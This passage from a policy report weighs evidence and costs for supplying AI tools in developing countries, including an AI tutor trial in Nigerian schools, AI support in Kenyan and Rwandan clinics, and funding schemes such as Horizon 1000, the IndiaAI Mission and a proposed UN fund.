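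This looks like very strong evidence that the investments are complements, but the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The figures for each investment alone are for a hypothetical Ethiopia that built only one of them. Vanden Eynde and Wren-Lewis point out that Moneke could not estimate the effect of electricity alone from actual districts.

Vanden Eynde and Wren-Lewis also describe research on support and upkeep. In Ethiopia, one researcher found that roads and agricultural extension services complemented each other. In India, an infrastructure maintenance programme in poorer districts raised consumption more in villages that already had paved roads and electricity.

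Blimpo argues that internet access and electricity are complements too, partly because power companies need customers who own electrical devices and earn enough to pay their bills. Blimpo's team reviewed the plans for 106 World Bank energy and digital projects in Africa, approved between 2010 and 2020, and found little coordination between the two kinds. The review did not measure how much people lost as a result.

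Researchers could measure the loss by checking whether, after a cable arrived, employment rose more in towns with steady power than in towns with frequent cuts. Towns with steady power are probably larger and richer, so researchers would have to separate the effect of power from these and other differences. They would also need accurate records of who could get online, which Hjort and Poulsen lacked.

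### An AI tutor in Nigerian schools

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by a World Bank team (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), tested an after-school programme that supplied an AI tutor along with much of what pupils needed to use it. The trial took place at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, the capital of Edo State in southern Nigeria. About half of the eligible pupils, who were typically 15, asked to join. The researchers randomly offered places to 657 of them, while another 671 had only their ordinary lessons.

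The programme ran for six weeks in June and July 2024, with two 90-minute sessions a week. About 30 pupils at a time worked in pairs at the school's computers, practising English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers received three days of training, a handbook and a guide to each session. They gave pupils a prepared opening prompt, with instructions for the chatbot to teach rather than just give answers, then walked around the room to keep everyone on task. The schools got online through routers and mobile signals. Power cuts and lost connections were common, but pupils could use the chatbot for most of the sessions.

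The table gives the gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary.

| Test | Gain | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Digital skills | 0.14 | −0.01 to 0.29 |
| All three combined | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.44 |
| The schools' own English exam | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.34 |

A gain of 0.24 would move a pupil from 50th to about 59th from the bottom in a group of 100. The schools' exam covered the whole year's work, so pupils seem to have learned more than the topics in the sessions.

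Many pupils missed the final test, which is the trial's main weakness. Of the pupils with a place, 64 percent took it, compared with only 50 percent of the others. If the absent pupils in the comparison group were mostly strong ones, the programme would look better than it was. De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways, estimating the gain in English at between 0.20 and 0.24 with one method and at 0.19 with the other. The benefit also depended heavily on the largest school. Without that school, the combined gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and its margin of error included zero.

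The study may also have understated the benefit, because some pupils from the comparison group got into the early sessions and many pupils with places had trouble creating accounts. A World Bank check of the paper's data and code, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (San Martin and Sajid, 2025), reproduced every table and chart. This makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't correct for the missing test results.

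Pupils with higher earlier marks and those from better-off homes gained more. For many of the poorest pupils, the sessions were among the first times they had used a computer. A few introductory lessons might therefore help them catch up, though nobody tested this in Edo.

### Which part of the package worked?

The pupils with places got up to 18 extra hours of English, along with trained teachers, prepared prompts, computers, an internet connection and the AI tutor. The comparison group got none of these after school. The trial measured the effect of the whole package, so its results don't isolate GPT-4's contribution.

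De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time with teachers explains the gain, because tutoring usually achieves little in large groups. They recommend a trial in which teachers tutor some pupils without any technology. In India, an after-school programme using older software that adjusted exercises to each pupil's level raised Hindi scores by 0.23 standard deviations, almost the same as the gain in English in Edo. The Indian programme took four and a half months, compared with six weeks in Edo, but did not use a chatbot.

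A trial in El Salvador (Büchel and others, 2022) did separate the effects of teachers and software. It gave three groups of primary school pupils the same number of extra mathematics lessons. One group had a teacher, another had learning software and a technical supervisor, and the third had the software and a teacher. The software lessons worked better than ordinary teaching, and adding a teacher improved them little. Many of the country's teachers were poorly qualified, so this may not hold everywhere. Still, the trial shows that human support can overlap with what software does instead of adding to it.

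The prepared prompts may have mattered more. In Türkiye, Bastani and others gave some secondary school pupils an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. When the researchers took the chatbots away, pupils who had used the ordinary one scored 17 percent lower than classmates who had had neither. The version with hints largely avoided this harm. All the sessions in Edo used prepared prompts, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without them.

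The trial also provides little evidence about electricity and internet access. De Simone and colleagues chose schools that already had computer labs, which excludes most of the schools where infrastructure is the main problem. Monitors recorded power and internet faults at each session, so researchers could check whether pupils learned less where faults were frequent. But schools with frequent faults may also have had weaker pupils or less organised staff.

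A better test would start with schools that have no computer lab. Researchers could give one group a lab with power, internet and ordinary learning software, a second group an AI tutor by text message on basic phones, a third group both, and a fourth neither. The trials of Penda's clinical tool and the Kenyan business adviser did not test support separately from the AI, but a health ministry could do so by giving some clinics an AI tool, some regular coaching, some both and some neither. The coaching would have to cover general clinical practice so that it would also be useful to clinics without the tool.

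### What carries over from earlier technologies

AI users have much the same basic physical needs as users of earlier technologies, such as power and a device. The studies of electricity and laptops also show that people may do little with new equipment at first. A project that measures success only by the number of connections or tablets could therefore meet all its targets even if its users gain nothing.

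The sizes of these effects do not apply to other settings. Roads and electricity worked together in India because of pumps, seeds and markets, which do not help predict whether a school should buy batteries before tablets. Averages from one country can also mislead planners in another, as the different results for electricity in Kenya and South Africa suggest.

AI may need fewer complementary investments than earlier technologies because it can supply some of the guidance itself. An AI tutor can detect that a child is stuck and explain the problem in another way, which the laptops in Peru could not do. If that works well, a school with few good teachers could gain more from AI than from laptops. The results from El Salvador make this plausible, but the weaker gains among poorer pupils in Edo suggest that some users will still need a person to help them get started.

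AI also changes faster than researchers can finish a trial. Even if a current model tutors better than the one used in Edo, a new trial of the programme might not show a larger effect, because pupils in the comparison group may now be using a chatbot at home.

### Would the money do more as ordinary spending?

A ministry deciding whether to fund an AI programme needs to know whether it would achieve more than spending the same money on teachers, textbooks or nurses. The programme in Edo cost about $48 a pupil, or $31,669 in total. Developing lesson materials made up almost a third of the total, and equipment about an eighth. The total includes six weeks' wear on the hardware rather than its full price, and excludes electricity and school buildings.

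A school without a lab would have to pay for one. Fifteen laptops at $300 each would cost $4,500. Running them at 40 watts each, plus a 12-watt router, for three hours a day would take about 525 watts of solar panels. At $6 a watt including batteries, the panels would cost $3,150, bringing the total to $7,650. If the equipment lasts four years and 150 pupils take the course each year, the lab adds about $13 a pupil. In a rural school with only 50 pupils in the year group, it adds about $38.

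De Simone and colleagues cite a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries in which the median gain in reading was 0.14 standard deviations. That gives a break-even price for an ordinary programme with a typical effect:

break-even price = cost of the AI programme × 0.14 ÷ 0.24

| School | Cost of the AI programme per pupil | An ordinary programme is better value below |
|---|---|---|
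| Already has a lab | $48 | $28 |
| Needs a lab, 150 pupils a year | $61 | $36 |
| Needs a lab, 50 pupils a year | $86 | $50 |

Repeating the course would cost less, because the school would not have to develop the lessons again. The comparison is also rough, because pupils in different trials took different tests, and many were younger.

De Simone and colleagues estimate that the programme's gain in English is worth 1.5 years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria, a figure that is high partly because pupils there learn so little in an ordinary year. They also estimate benefits of $161 to $260 for every dollar spent, compared with an average of $65 that they cite for programmes that use technology to teach children at their own level. Another review ranked such programmes among the best investments in education.

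The estimate for Edo assumes that six weeks of tutoring will raise pupils' wages by 14 percent throughout a 40-year career, a figure based on what extra learning is worth in Kenya. The researchers did not follow pupils beyond July 2024. If wages rise by only a tenth of that amount, the benefits would still be at least $16 for each dollar spent, but if pupils forget what they learned before they start work, there may be no wage gain. The researchers designed the programme themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

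A ministry should also compare AI programmes with each other. Rori, a text-message tutor that pupils in Ghana used on a phone for an hour a week, raised mathematics scores by 0.36 standard deviations for about $5 a pupil. That figure may leave out costs that the $48 in Edo includes, but a ministry should probably still try a phone-based tutor before building labs solely for AI lessons.

The comparison is harder for AI in clinics. For the small rural clinic with 10,000 visits a year, the tablets, connection, training, support and AI fees cost about $2,000 a year. At $3 an hour, the same money would pay for about 670 hours of a clinician's time. If the tool lengthened visits as much as it did at Penda, it would also take about 570 hours of clinicians' time a year. Spending the money on a clinician instead could therefore give the clinic about 1,240 more hours with patients, more than half of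 a full-time job. Clinicians at Penda made fewer errors with the tool, but neither trial found that patients recovered significantly better, so a clinic with long queues would probably do better to hire someone.

If the clinic needs tablets and a connection for its records anyway, the only extra costs are training, support and AI fees. These come to about $880 a year, which would pay for about 290 hours. A nurse who works alone may also gain more from a second opinion than clinicians at Penda did, especially where the health service has money for another post but cannot fill it.

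## How governments, international bodies and nonprofits have supplied infrastructure with AI

Rwanda has about one health worker for every 1,000 patients, a quarter of the recommended number, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). In January 2026, Rwanda became the first country to join Horizon 1000, a programme from OpenAI and the Gates Foundation to bring AI tools to African clinics.

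Mission 300 supplies electricity and Giga connects schools to the internet, whether or not the people they serve use AI. Horizon 1000 starts with the AI tool, and it is not clear how much else it will provide. The table compares Horizon 1000 with Rwanda's own electronic health records, the Indian government's AI programme, a computing scheme run by Italy and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), and Google's investments in Africa.

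| | Horizon 1000 | Rwanda's health records | IndiaAI Mission | AI Hub for Sustainable Development | Google in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Not announced | Not specified | No | No | No |
| Connection | Not announced | Not specified | No | No | Undersea cable |
| Devices | Not announced | Not specified | No | An offer of used phones | Phones on credit |
| Compute | OpenAI's technology | One central record system | Subsidised chips | Donated chip-hours | Google's AI models |
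| Support | Technical help | Staff training | Courses | Help for start-ups | Training |
| Finance | Grants and gifts in kind | Public and donor money | Subsidies | Credits and contacts with investors | Investment and loans |
| Pledged | $50 million | No single figure | About $1.25 billion over five years | No single figure | $1 billion over five years |
| Spent | Not published | Not published | About $110 million in two years | Computing worth perhaps $4.5 million | No public breakdown |
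| Working at the latest date | Still a plan in July 2026 | About 350 health centres | About 38,000 chips on offer in late 2025 | 130 start-ups had used it by June 2026 | Cable in service |
| Who pays afterwards | Not announced | The government, probably with donors | Taxpayers or users | The start-ups | Google and its customers |
| Known outside evaluation | None | None | None | None | None, only forecasts that Google paid for |

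### Horizon 1000 and Rwanda's clinics

OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, which should reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. The AI tools would help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. Rwanda planned to test them first in more than 50 clinics. HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries.

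The partners do not appear to have published any results yet. In July 2026, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described putting AI into clinics as a plan. When the Gates Foundation held an event on AI in Dakar that October, a leading health example came from Penda Health in Kenya, which had its AI tool long before Horizon 1000 began. THISDAYLIVE's *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa’s Development Challenges* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, saw a four-month-old baby with a fever and a runny nose. The tool flagged the baby's fast breathing and heartbeat, and further tests found a heart defect. The case illustrates well what the tool can do, but not how often it helps. The child also needed a specialist and medicines, which a remote clinic may not have.

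The randomised trial at Penda is better evidence, and it found no significant improvement in patients' recovery. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* states that the Gates Foundation paid for the trial, so the trial is not fully independent of Horizon 1000. It tested GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), so a newer model might do better.

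The trial's cost results are more encouraging. Agweyu and colleagues put the model's fee at 4 cents per patient and found that patients whose clinician had the tool spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. That saving is almost four times the fee, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the money goes to whoever buys the medicine. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, so the longer visits during Penda's earlier rollout may have been a temporary problem.

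At 4 cents a visit, a clinic with 10,000 visits a year would pay $400 a year, and 1,000 such clinics would pay $400,000. At that price, the small solar-powered clinic budgeted for earlier would need about $23,500 over five years for everything from batteries to training. Horizon 1000's $50 million is $50,000 per clinic, which could in principle cover all of this. But part of the total is technology and staff time, and OpenAI does not say how much is cash. Its announcement does not mention electricity, connections, devices or who will pay after 2028.

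Rwanda already has some of the infrastructure that AI tools need. Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools* reports that about 70 percent of the country's roughly 500 health centres use eBuzima, the national electronic record system. At one centre, a nurse checking the system's patient list noticed that a pregnant woman with a previous caesarean had passed her date for referral to hospital, and referred her at once without help from AI. The Global Fund's *Rwanda Digital Health Case Study* gives a lower estimate of eBuzima's reach, 60 percent of health facilities, perhaps because its figure is older or covers other kinds of facility.

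All these sites use one version of eBuzima that Rwanda manages centrally, which should make it much easier to add an AI tool or fix a fault. In April 2025, the country also opened a health intelligence centre that combines data from community health workers, health centres and hospitals, according to The New Times' *Rwanda to benefit from Bill Gates 50m AI healthcare initiative*. The Gates Foundation has separately promised up to $7.5 million over three years for a Rwandan centre that helps AI projects expand.

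Roughly 350 Rwandan health centres therefore have electronic records that an AI tool could read, and 150 do not. If all of the 50 or so test clinics have electronic records, the test will reveal little about clinics without them. Penda's results have the same limitation because all its staff have access to the record system, as Obong’o and colleagues note. Rwanda has too few health centres to make up the 1,000 clinics alone, so most of the difficult sites may be in countries that join later.

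### Subsidised chips in India and donated computing for African start-ups

In March 2024, India's government approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The largest part subsidises chips that private data centres rent to start-ups, universities and public bodies. By late 2025, the mission offered about 38,000 chips at an average of roughly 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. The rest of the money pays for work such as datasets, training and support for start-ups. Users have to arrange their own electricity and internet access.

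The mission has spent its money slowly. India's budget papers estimate spending of 173 crore rupees in the first financial year and 800 crore in the second, together about 9 percent of the five-year total. This may mean that the government pays only for computing people use, which would be sensible. It may also mean that few people want the chips or that the paperwork takes too long. The government could settle the question by publishing the share of hours the chips are in use.

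The AI Hub for Sustainable Development also concentrates on computing, but provides it for free. Italy's industry ministry and UNDP launched the hub in Rome in June 2025, with the endorsement of the G7 group of rich countries. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that the hub allocated 1.5 million chip-hours to 130 African innovators, using the Italian computing centre Cineca and credits from Amazon and Microsoft. At $3 an hour, that is worth $4.5 million, or about $35,000 per innovator. The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution* also covers the programme, but reports 120 ventures from more than 300 applications, with support running from November 2025 to April 2026.

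After the hub's first year, UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) reported that the start-ups had produced AI systems ready for use and signed seven partnerships. Software from one start-up, Chestify AI Labs, has screened nearly 50,000 patients by reading chest X-rays. Another, Crane AI Labs, processed Luganda, a Ugandan language, on Cineca's Leonardo supercomputer. These are UNDP's own examples, and some of this work might have happened without the hub. Comparing the 120 ventures with similar applicants who just missed selection would show more fairly what the free computing achieved.

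Six months of free computing suits a start-up that needs to train or adapt a model once. To serve customers every day afterwards, the start-up needs income, and its customers need power and phones. Participants at the hub's June meeting discussed voice tools that work offline, and a company called Twist expressed interest in supplying refurbished phones, tablets and laptops for these tools but did not promise to deliver any.

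UNDP and the African Development Bank hope to mobilise up to $10 billion through their AI 10 Billion Initiative, partly for start-ups, data infrastructure and regional data embassies, and to generate up to 45 million jobs by 2035. That is about $222 per job, which would not pay for many jobs directly, so the forecast must rely heavily on wider economic growth. In October 2026, eight months after the launch, UNDP (2026) described a visit to the bank as a step "from launch to delivery", which suggests that most of the money has yet to arrive.

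Italy has also committed 10 billion shillings to AI infrastructure in 14 African countries, according to Capital FM's *Italy Commits Sh10 Billion to Ai Infrastructure in Africa* (2026). If these are Kenyan shillings, the total is about $77 million, or an average of $5.5 million per country. That would buy each country around 95 chips at the price per chip in Cassava's deal with NVIDIA.

### Google's cable, phones and AI accounts

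In October 2021, Google promised to invest $1 billion in Africa over five years. Some of this went to Equiano, an undersea cable that runs from Portugal to South Africa and also serves Togo, Nigeria and Namibia. Google worked with the Kenyan mobile operator Safaricom to let customers buy smartphones in instalments. It also announced $50 million for investment in start-ups and $10 million in low-interest loans for small businesses. In 2025 it offered university students in several African countries a free year of its paid AI plan.

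Google's projects cover more of what an AI user needs than the announced parts of Horizon 1000 do, but they do not necessarily reach the same people. The cable and the free AI plan might both help a student in Lagos, but they would probably not help a nurse in a village without electricity or a mobile signal.

Google has a commercial reason to keep the cable working because its own services use it, so the cable will probably outlast most donor projects. The AI plan is more like an introductory offer, since it is free for a year and then students have to start paying or go back to the free version.

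### How cuts in foreign aid have affected AI programmes

These programmes expanded as governments were cutting aid. Adegoke (2026) points out in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the two organisations announced Horizon 1000 about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID. By March 2025, the United States had cancelled about 83 percent of the agency's programmes. Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5 percent of national income to 0.3 percent by 2027. In mid-2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projected that total aid from rich countries would fall by 9 to 17 percent that year.

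US aid cuts have harmed AI projects largely by disrupting things they depend on. The end of Power Africa removed advisers who helped arrange electricity projects. The United States also stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had collected household data in about 90 countries, and its famine warning service went offline for months. Developers need this kind of data to adapt AI tools to local conditions and check whether the tools work. The Gates Foundation later temporarily funded some of the surveys.

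The Gates Foundation is now one of the largest donors to AI for development. In September 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Education and health each get about 40 percent, though some of the education money is for American classrooms. Farming gets 10 percent, and the last 10 percent, about $100 million, is for digital foundations such as datasets in neglected languages. The plan's aims include affordable access to AI, but it sets no money aside specifically for electricity or devices.

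The Gates Foundation's $1 billion for AI is far too little to replace the lost aid. In the *2026 Gates Foundation Annual Letter*, chief executive Mark Suzman writes that wealthy countries have withdrawn tens of billions of dollars from health and development (Suzman, 2026). Even if the loss were only $20 billion, the foundation's $1 billion would replace 5 percent of it. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* reports that Suzman expects AI spending to grow but does not believe that efficiencies from AI can make up for the cuts (Bishop, 2026). An AI assistant is of little use to a clinic that has lost the nurse who would use it or the medicine it recommends.

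The Gates Foundation also cannot pay for upkeep indefinitely, because it plans to spend another $200 billion over 20 years and then close (*The road to 2045*).

The United States has begun to replace some of its health aid with agreements that require recipient governments to pay more. Under a deal signed in December 2025, it would give Kenya up to $1.6 billion over five years, while Kenya would raise its own health spending by $850 million. This makes it clearer who is supposed to pay later. But the agreement also covers health data, and a Kenyan court suspended that part within days over privacy concerns.

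### The proposed UN fund

A donor or company can choose the countries where it expects the best results or the most customers, and an international fund could serve the others. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an expert panel that advised the UN proposed a global fund to help developing countries obtain shared computing, datasets, models and testing tools. That September, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of financing AI capacity.

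Guterres responded with *Innovative Voluntary Financing Options for Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building* (2025), which proposed a fund with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. Governments, companies, foundations and development banks could contribute money or gifts in kind, such as computing time. Existing funds could also take part. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 percent of a single technology company's annual revenue.

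With $3 billion, the fund could buy about 52,000 chips at the price of Cassava's deal, or equip about 128,000 small clinics for five years at $23,500 each, including solar power, tablets, connections and the AI tool. ESMAP estimates that installing solar power at the most suitable schools and health centres would cost $2.4 billion, which would take most of the money. The expert panel's proposal focused on computing, data and tools for developers, which would mainly help countries adapt AI and do much less for clinics that cannot yet use existing tools.

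Countries agree on the goal of building AI capacity more readily than on how to fund it. Developing countries, which negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77 and China, have pressed for more finance. China sponsored a resolution on AI capacity-building that the General Assembly adopted without a vote in July 2024, with more than 140 countries as co-sponsors. China has also promised training workshops for developing countries and proposed a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

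The United States sponsored an earlier resolution that supported closing digital divides, but its position has changed under President Trump. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The United States can still help poorer countries under this policy, but it prefers to do so through trade. A 2025 presidential order created a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications to buyers who can afford them.

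In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but neither provides funding. In February 2026, the fund still had a target but no budget. Contributions would be voluntary, so the fund might have no money to spend even if it were later opened.

### Sharing AI's benefits

The UN fund is one of several proposals for leading AI countries and companies to share what they gain from AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to AI systems, and the money made from AI.

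Sharing access is the quickest option, because a company can open accounts in another country in minutes. This may be all that people with a phone and a connection need, but most people in low-income countries do not use the internet. If a company gives away 100,000 accounts that it normally sells for $20 a month, it can describe this as a gift of $24 million a year. But if only a quarter of the recipients are online, 75,000 accounts will go unused. With $24 million in cash, a ministry could instead buy about 444,000 basic internet phones at the 2024 price of $54. However, the company might never offer that much cash, because the accounts probably cost it much less than their list price.

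Sharing resources helps local developers more than users. In September 2024, the US State Department and eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, announced more than $100 million for a partnership to widen access to AI through models, computing credits, training and local datasets. These could help a developer in Kampala build a better tool, but they would not help a clinic that has nowhere to charge a tablet. The partnership began four months before the administration that organised it left office, so it had little time to become established.

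Money is the most flexible gift because the recipient can spend it on whatever is missing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest one way to raise it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. Suppose a company promises 1 percent of any annual profit above 0.1 percent of world output. With world output at $120 trillion, the threshold is $120 billion, so a company that earned $220 billion would give

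1% × ($220 billion − $120 billion) = $1 billion

One such company could contribute enough each year to meet the low end of the UN fund's target range. But the promise raises no money until a company becomes that profitable, and clinics need electricity now. A company might also move its profits or ask a friendly court to release it from the promise. Small annual contributions starting immediately would raise less at first but be much easier to plan around.

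### One supplier for everything, or several?

A single supplier is easier to hold to account. Suppose a clinic buys its power, connection, tablets and AI service from four companies, and each part works 98 percent of the time, as its contract requires. If the faults are independent, the whole system works only about 92 percent of the time (0.98⁴), yet no company has broken its contract. A single supplier that promises 98 percent for the whole system has to find and repair faults in any part of it.

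A combined contract can also start sooner. If a ministry buys four items one after another and each purchase takes six months, the clinic waits two years, and the tablets may be out of date before it has electricity. The ministry could make the four purchases at the same time, but it would need more staff to coordinate them.

The main objection to bundling is that a government that depends on one donor or company for everything may be unable to refuse a price rise or a change in the rules on data. Supporters reply that a contract can keep the parts separate. In Rwanda, for example, the health ministry could connect a different model to eBuzima if OpenAI's terms became unacceptable. Few countries are in such a strong position, and a ministry has far less room to bargain if the supplier also provides the record system.

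Donors' priorities may also not match the most urgent local need. A foundation that funds AI for clinics may not want to pay for a power line, even if the power line would save more lives. Horizon 1000 chose to start in a country that had already invested in digital health. Its supporters can reasonably argue that a new tool should start where it has a good chance of working, but that argument weakens as the programme grows. The partners could show that they are not just choosing easy sites by publishing how many of the 1,000 clinics lacked reliable power or internet when they joined.

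Another objection is that pilots end. The AI Hub's computing support lasted about six months, and Google's free plan lasts a year. Defenders can answer that pilots are meant to end when a tool does not help, but useful tools often stop too. The donor and the ministry should therefore agree beforehand on what result would justify continuing.

A capable ministry would probably do best to make one organisation responsible for the whole service, while the ministry owns the records, tablets and solar panels and keeps the right to replace the AI model. A ministry with very few technical staff may have to accept a donor's complete package at first, but it will depend on that donor less if the package pays local technicians from the beginning.
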